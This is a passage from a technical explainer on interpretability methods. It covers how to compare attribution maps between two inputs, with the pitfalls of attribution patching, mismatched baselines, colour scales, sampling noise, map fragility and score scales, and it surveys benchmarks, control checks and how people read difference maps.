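The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The method in the last column integrates the gradient for one attention head at a time, so it estimates the effect of a single patch.

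| Model and task | Single gradient | With second-order term | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

Zhang and Wang estimate that computing the missing entries would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The corrections nearly solve the problem for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but barely reduce it for facts. This may be partly because the second prompt for facts replaced one token with a random one instead of a matching alternative.

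Errors of this size can remove a component from a circuit. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but it ranked 27th when the effect was estimated with a single gradient. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to correct the estimates. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

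They also found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so errors measured on some prompts can be used to correct the average effect over others. This correction cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% for factual prompts in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the task with names in one of them. The patches used to learn the correction came mostly from components with large estimates, which may not have been typical.

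### Prompts that don't line up

Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts that match token for token. Zhang and Wang restrict their method to single-token changes and leave longer ones to future work. They couldn't run most of their comparison on one task for Gemma-2-2B, because it requires patching a two-digit number as one token and Gemma splits such numbers into two tokens.

Words in two prompts can be hard to match up by position, just as pixels in two photographs can. If the first prompt begins "John and Mary went" and the second begins "John and Mary Ann went", every later word shifts by one position, and a patch at the fourth word replaces the activation for "went" with the one for "Ann". Adding up a component's scores over all positions, as Li and Subramani do, doesn't help, because the formula subtracts the activations position by position before adding. One can still swap activations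 at the last token, where the model makes a prediction for both prompts, but that doesn't show which earlier words the information came from.

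## What can make a comparison of two maps misleading?

Even when two prompts match token for token, their attribution maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the prompts. The analyst may have computed the maps with different settings or drawn them on different scales, or random error may be larger than the difference of interest.

Sarpong and Commey state that when two attribution methods disagree about a prediction, the disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing inputs and a definition of an absent feature. They wrote this about two methods and one input, but the same principle applies to comparing maps across two inputs, where everything except the input has to stay the same.

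Two attribution maps can differ only because they were computed with different baselines. For a model that multiplies two features, Integrated Gradients gives the input (1, 1) attributions of (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). If an analyst used the first baseline for one loan applicant and the second for another, the maps could differ by (0.5, −0.5) even if the applicants were identical.

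Software can cause this without anyone noticing. A common baseline for a photograph is a blurred copy of the same photograph, which gives every input its own baseline. The difference of maps then adds up to

$$[f(x) - f(x_{\text{blur}})] - [f(y) - f(y_{\text{blur}})],$$

which can be far from $f(x) - f(y)$. Methods that adapt their path to the input cause a similar problem. So can a change in how a system encodes its data. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that gave identical outputs for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients produced different maps for the two networks when the baseline was zero, but not when it was a black image in each network's own encoding.

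Using a different method for each input is even more misleading. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend checking first that both maps explain the same output and use the same features, then that the baselines match, and finally how much each map changes with a larger computing budget. A disagreement between the maps is worth interpreting only if it remains after these checks.

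### Two maps on two colour scales

Plotting software usually stretches each map to fill the whole colour range. If three regions score (8, 4, 0) in one photograph and (0.8, 0.4, 0) in another, the plotted maps look identical, although the first region contributed ten times as much in the first photograph.

The usual display of attribution maps removes their magnitudes, which can hide differences between them. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, measured these differences for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. For photographs with several labelled objects, they made one map per object and compared the maps in pairs. Nearly all pixels matched in whether their score was zero, but the maps' average scores differed by 0% to 80% of the larger average, so one map could be five times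 as strong as the other. Some information about the class was in the magnitudes, although critics had concluded that such maps contain none.

Gu and Tresp addressed this by dividing each map by its total, separately for each colour channel, and then subtracting one map from the other. They avoided dividing by the maximum because the highest value is often an outlier. As with the maps of the two cars, this compares proportions and loses any difference in overall strength. For methods that satisfy completeness, it is better to leave the scores unscaled, since they are already in the units of the model's output. Both maps should then be drawn on one colour scale, with the range printed beside it. If a few extreme pixels make the rest hard to see, the same cap should apply to both maps.

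### Subtraction adds up the errors

Many attribution methods estimate their scores from random samples. The errors in two independent estimates don't cancel when one subtracts them. For feature $i$, with scores $r_i$ and $s_i$,

$$\text{Var}(r_i - s_i) = \text{Var}(r_i) + \text{Var}(s_i) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_i, s_i).$$

Suppose a feature's true scores are 10 for one input and 9 for the other, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. Each map alone is quite accurate, but the true difference is only 1 and its estimate has a standard error of 1.41. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimated difference has the wrong sign 24% of the time. Reducing its standard error until the true difference is 1.96 times as large would take about eight times as many samples.

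A picture makes this worse, because people look at the brightest spots. If 10,000 pixels have the same true scores in both maps, and each score is estimated with the same standard error of 1, the largest estimated difference will typically exceed 5 from noise alone. That pixel would look brighter than one with a real difference of 1.

Using the same random masks or feature orders for both inputs can increase the covariance term and so reduce the noise in the difference, with little extra computation. If the errors then have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.45. The gain depends on the model responding similarly to the same masks, so it is larger for two versions of a patient's record than for two unrelated photographs. Repeating the whole comparison with several seeds shows how much noise is left.

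The model can also add noise, since hosted language models don't always return the same numbers for identical requests. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, checked that the models under study returned exactly the same numbers each time.

### Nearly identical inputs with different maps

More samples don't help if the map itself is unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed photographs in ways that people could hardly see and that left the predicted label the same. In one case, a change they had deliberately searched for moved the highest scores from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. When they instead shifted each pixel randomly up or down by 8 brightness levels, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This held for plain gradients,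 DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate on purpose.

The cause is the curvature of the model's output. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. In a linear model, the gradient doesn't change. In a deep network with thousands of inputs, many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore don't blame the attribution methods, since the gradient correctly describes the network at both points.

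How much this matters depends on the type of comparison. For example, a model that returns the larger of two features outputs 1 for both $x = (1, 0.99)$ and $y = (0.99, 1)$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to whichever feature is larger.

| | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Map of $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference of maps | 1 | −1 | 0 |
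| Direct comparison | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0 |

Subtracting one map from the other makes it look as if two large effects cancelled, when the inputs barely differ. The direct comparison avoids this because it multiplies each gradient by the small change in the feature.

When an analyst does need the difference between two maps, they can make several copies of each input with faint noise added and ignore any difference no larger than the variation among the copies' maps. Adding up scores over regions also helps. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise shifted pockets of importance but left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact.

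### Should one compare scores or probabilities?

Most methods explain a class's raw score, but some explain its probability, which barely changes with the score when it is close to 0 or 1. Delaunay gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, either of which is enough to make the case urgent. Removing one might lower the log-odds of "urgent" (the logarithm of the odds) from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

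Measuring attributions in probability rather than log-odds distorts a comparison between patients. Suppose the same symptom adds 2 to the log-odds of two patients, from 5 to 7 for the first and from −1 to 1 for the second. The first patient's probability rises by 0.006 and the second's by 0.46. Comparing their probability maps would make the symptom appear about 80 times as important for the second patient, although it added the same amount to both patients' log-odds.

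Delaunay tested log-odds and probabilities with planted rules, such as an instruction to label a routine note urgent if it contained either of two code words. Shapley-based scores recovered the interaction between the words in 89% to 100% of cases when computed on log-odds, and in 57% to 82% when computed on probabilities. For rules that required both words, the scores did about equally well on either scale.

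There are also good arguments against raw scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every class's score leaves all probabilities unchanged but can change a gradient map of one score almost arbitrarily. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives GPT-2 as a practical example. Its raw score for the predicted word is around −100, so a method whose scores add up to that number mostly explains an arbitrary offset. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours probabilities, because they are the output the model is meant to produce.

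Experiments don't settle whether attribution maps should be computed from probabilities or raw scores. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching from probabilities to raw scores made the maps worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Yet *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a language model's predictions back to its components, uses raw scores because the signal passed back through the softmax vanishes when the model is very confident.

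Log-odds, or the margin between two classes, avoid both problems. They depend only on the probabilities, so a function added to every score cancels, and they don't flatten near 1. Their drawback is that a rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. A doctor who asks why a patient's risk went up probably cares far more about the second rise, so a map of the probability is the better choice for that question.

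### Pairs with a known answer

It is hard to tell whether a map is right, because nobody knows how much each pixel of a photograph matters to a network. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built cases where it is known which of two things matters more. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, to make 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects therefore matter much more to the object network.

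Their benchmark has three scores. One compares two models on the same image, and the other two compare two images on the same model.

| Score | What it measures | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | How much higher the object scores in the object network than in the scene network | TCAV, Grad-CAM |
| Input dependence | How often, in the scene network, the object scores lower than the piece of scene it covers | Grad-CAM, plain gradient |
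| Input independence | How often a visible patch that leaves the output almost unchanged also leaves the region's score within 10% of what it was | Grad-CAM, plain gradient |

(TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept, such as "dog", instead of scoring pixels, so only the first score applies to it.)

Yang and Kim also trained scene networks on datasets where dogs appeared in anywhere from one to all ten of the scene classes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog cut the accuracy for bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every class, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in its effect on accuracy, whereas guided backpropagation outlined the dog in every network.

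In the third test, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much higher scores in over 80% of images, even though it hardly affected the output. Yang and Kim suspect this happens because some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, multiply the gradient by the input, so a bright patch raises the scores directly. But they also dropped all negative scores and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. A patch with scores of +5 and −5 contributes nothing overall, but it would look important once the −5 was dropped. Some of the failures may therefore come from this processing.

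The plain gradient did well on the second and third scores but poorly on the first, so a method that compares inputs well may compare models badly. The benchmark tests only for false positives, so it would not detect that a method misses important features.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained networks to change their prediction whenever an image contains a hidden trigger pattern. They paired each image containing the trigger with a clean copy, so the trigger must account for the change in prediction. They then replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean copy and checked whether the original prediction returned. This resembles the copying test used with generated counterparts, except that the correct region is known in advance.

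A map meant to contrast two classes on one image can score well on an ordinary deletion test by marking what both classes share, because the test tracks only one class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in steps and tracking the difference between the two classes' probabilities.

### Controls for a single comparison

Benchmarks rank methods in general. A few cheap checks can show whether a particular comparison works as intended.

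| Control | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an input with itself, using new random seeds | Zero for every feature | Sampling noise |
| Swap the two inputs in a direct comparison | Every sign flips | Too few steps or samples, or a method without this symmetry |
| Use an additive model written by hand | $f_i(x_i) - f_i(y_i)$ for each feature, from both types of comparison | An error in the code |
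| Give the model random weights | A different map | A map that depends on the inputs but not on what the model learned |

Swapping the inputs can reveal errors in numerical integration. For the model $f(u) = u^2$ and the inputs 0 and 1, Integrated Gradients with ten steps, taking the gradient at the start of each, gives 0.9 from 0 to 1 and −1.1 from 1 to 0. The exact answers are 1 and −1. Swapping can't reveal errors when one map is subtracted from the other, because the signs of the difference always flip, even when both maps are wrong.

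Running the code on the advertiser's model, clicks times price, can show whether it computes the intended type of comparison. The direct comparison should give (3, 0), and the difference of maps should give (1.5, 1.5). An additive model can't show this because both types of comparison give the same result on it.

In a direct comparison, the check with random weights should cover only the pixels that differ between the two images, because identical pixels score zero whatever the weights are. Passing the check doesn't prove that a map is right. According to Sarpong and Commey, guided backpropagation fails the check on ordinary maps and Integrated Gradients passes.

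Comparing two inputs of the same class also helps. If the maps of two crows differ as much as the maps of a crow and a magpie, the second difference may reflect little more than ordinary variation between photographs.

### Do people read the comparison correctly?

A correct comparison can still mislead. Elisha and colleagues warn that people may misread a map if nobody tells them which question it answers. A map that marks fur texture may explain why a model predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but not why it predicted a dog rather than a cat.

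Recent experiments come close to testing this. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people maps of images that contained at least two objects and asked which object each map explained, without revealing the text prompt behind it. Each person judged single maps, not differences between maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students saw maps from three models side by side for the same image. They rated whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the model's classification, then chose the most comprehensible map. Those ratings and choices don't show whether the students read the maps correctly. In the earlier study of fashion photographs, people who called the maps helpful did worse than people who saw none.

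Difference maps seem especially easy to misread. A feature that supported both predictions, adding 3 points to the first and 1 to the second, scores +2. A feature that supported neither gets the same score if it added nothing to the first and counted 2 points against the second. Readers can tell these cases apart only if they also see the two original maps, drawn on the same scale.
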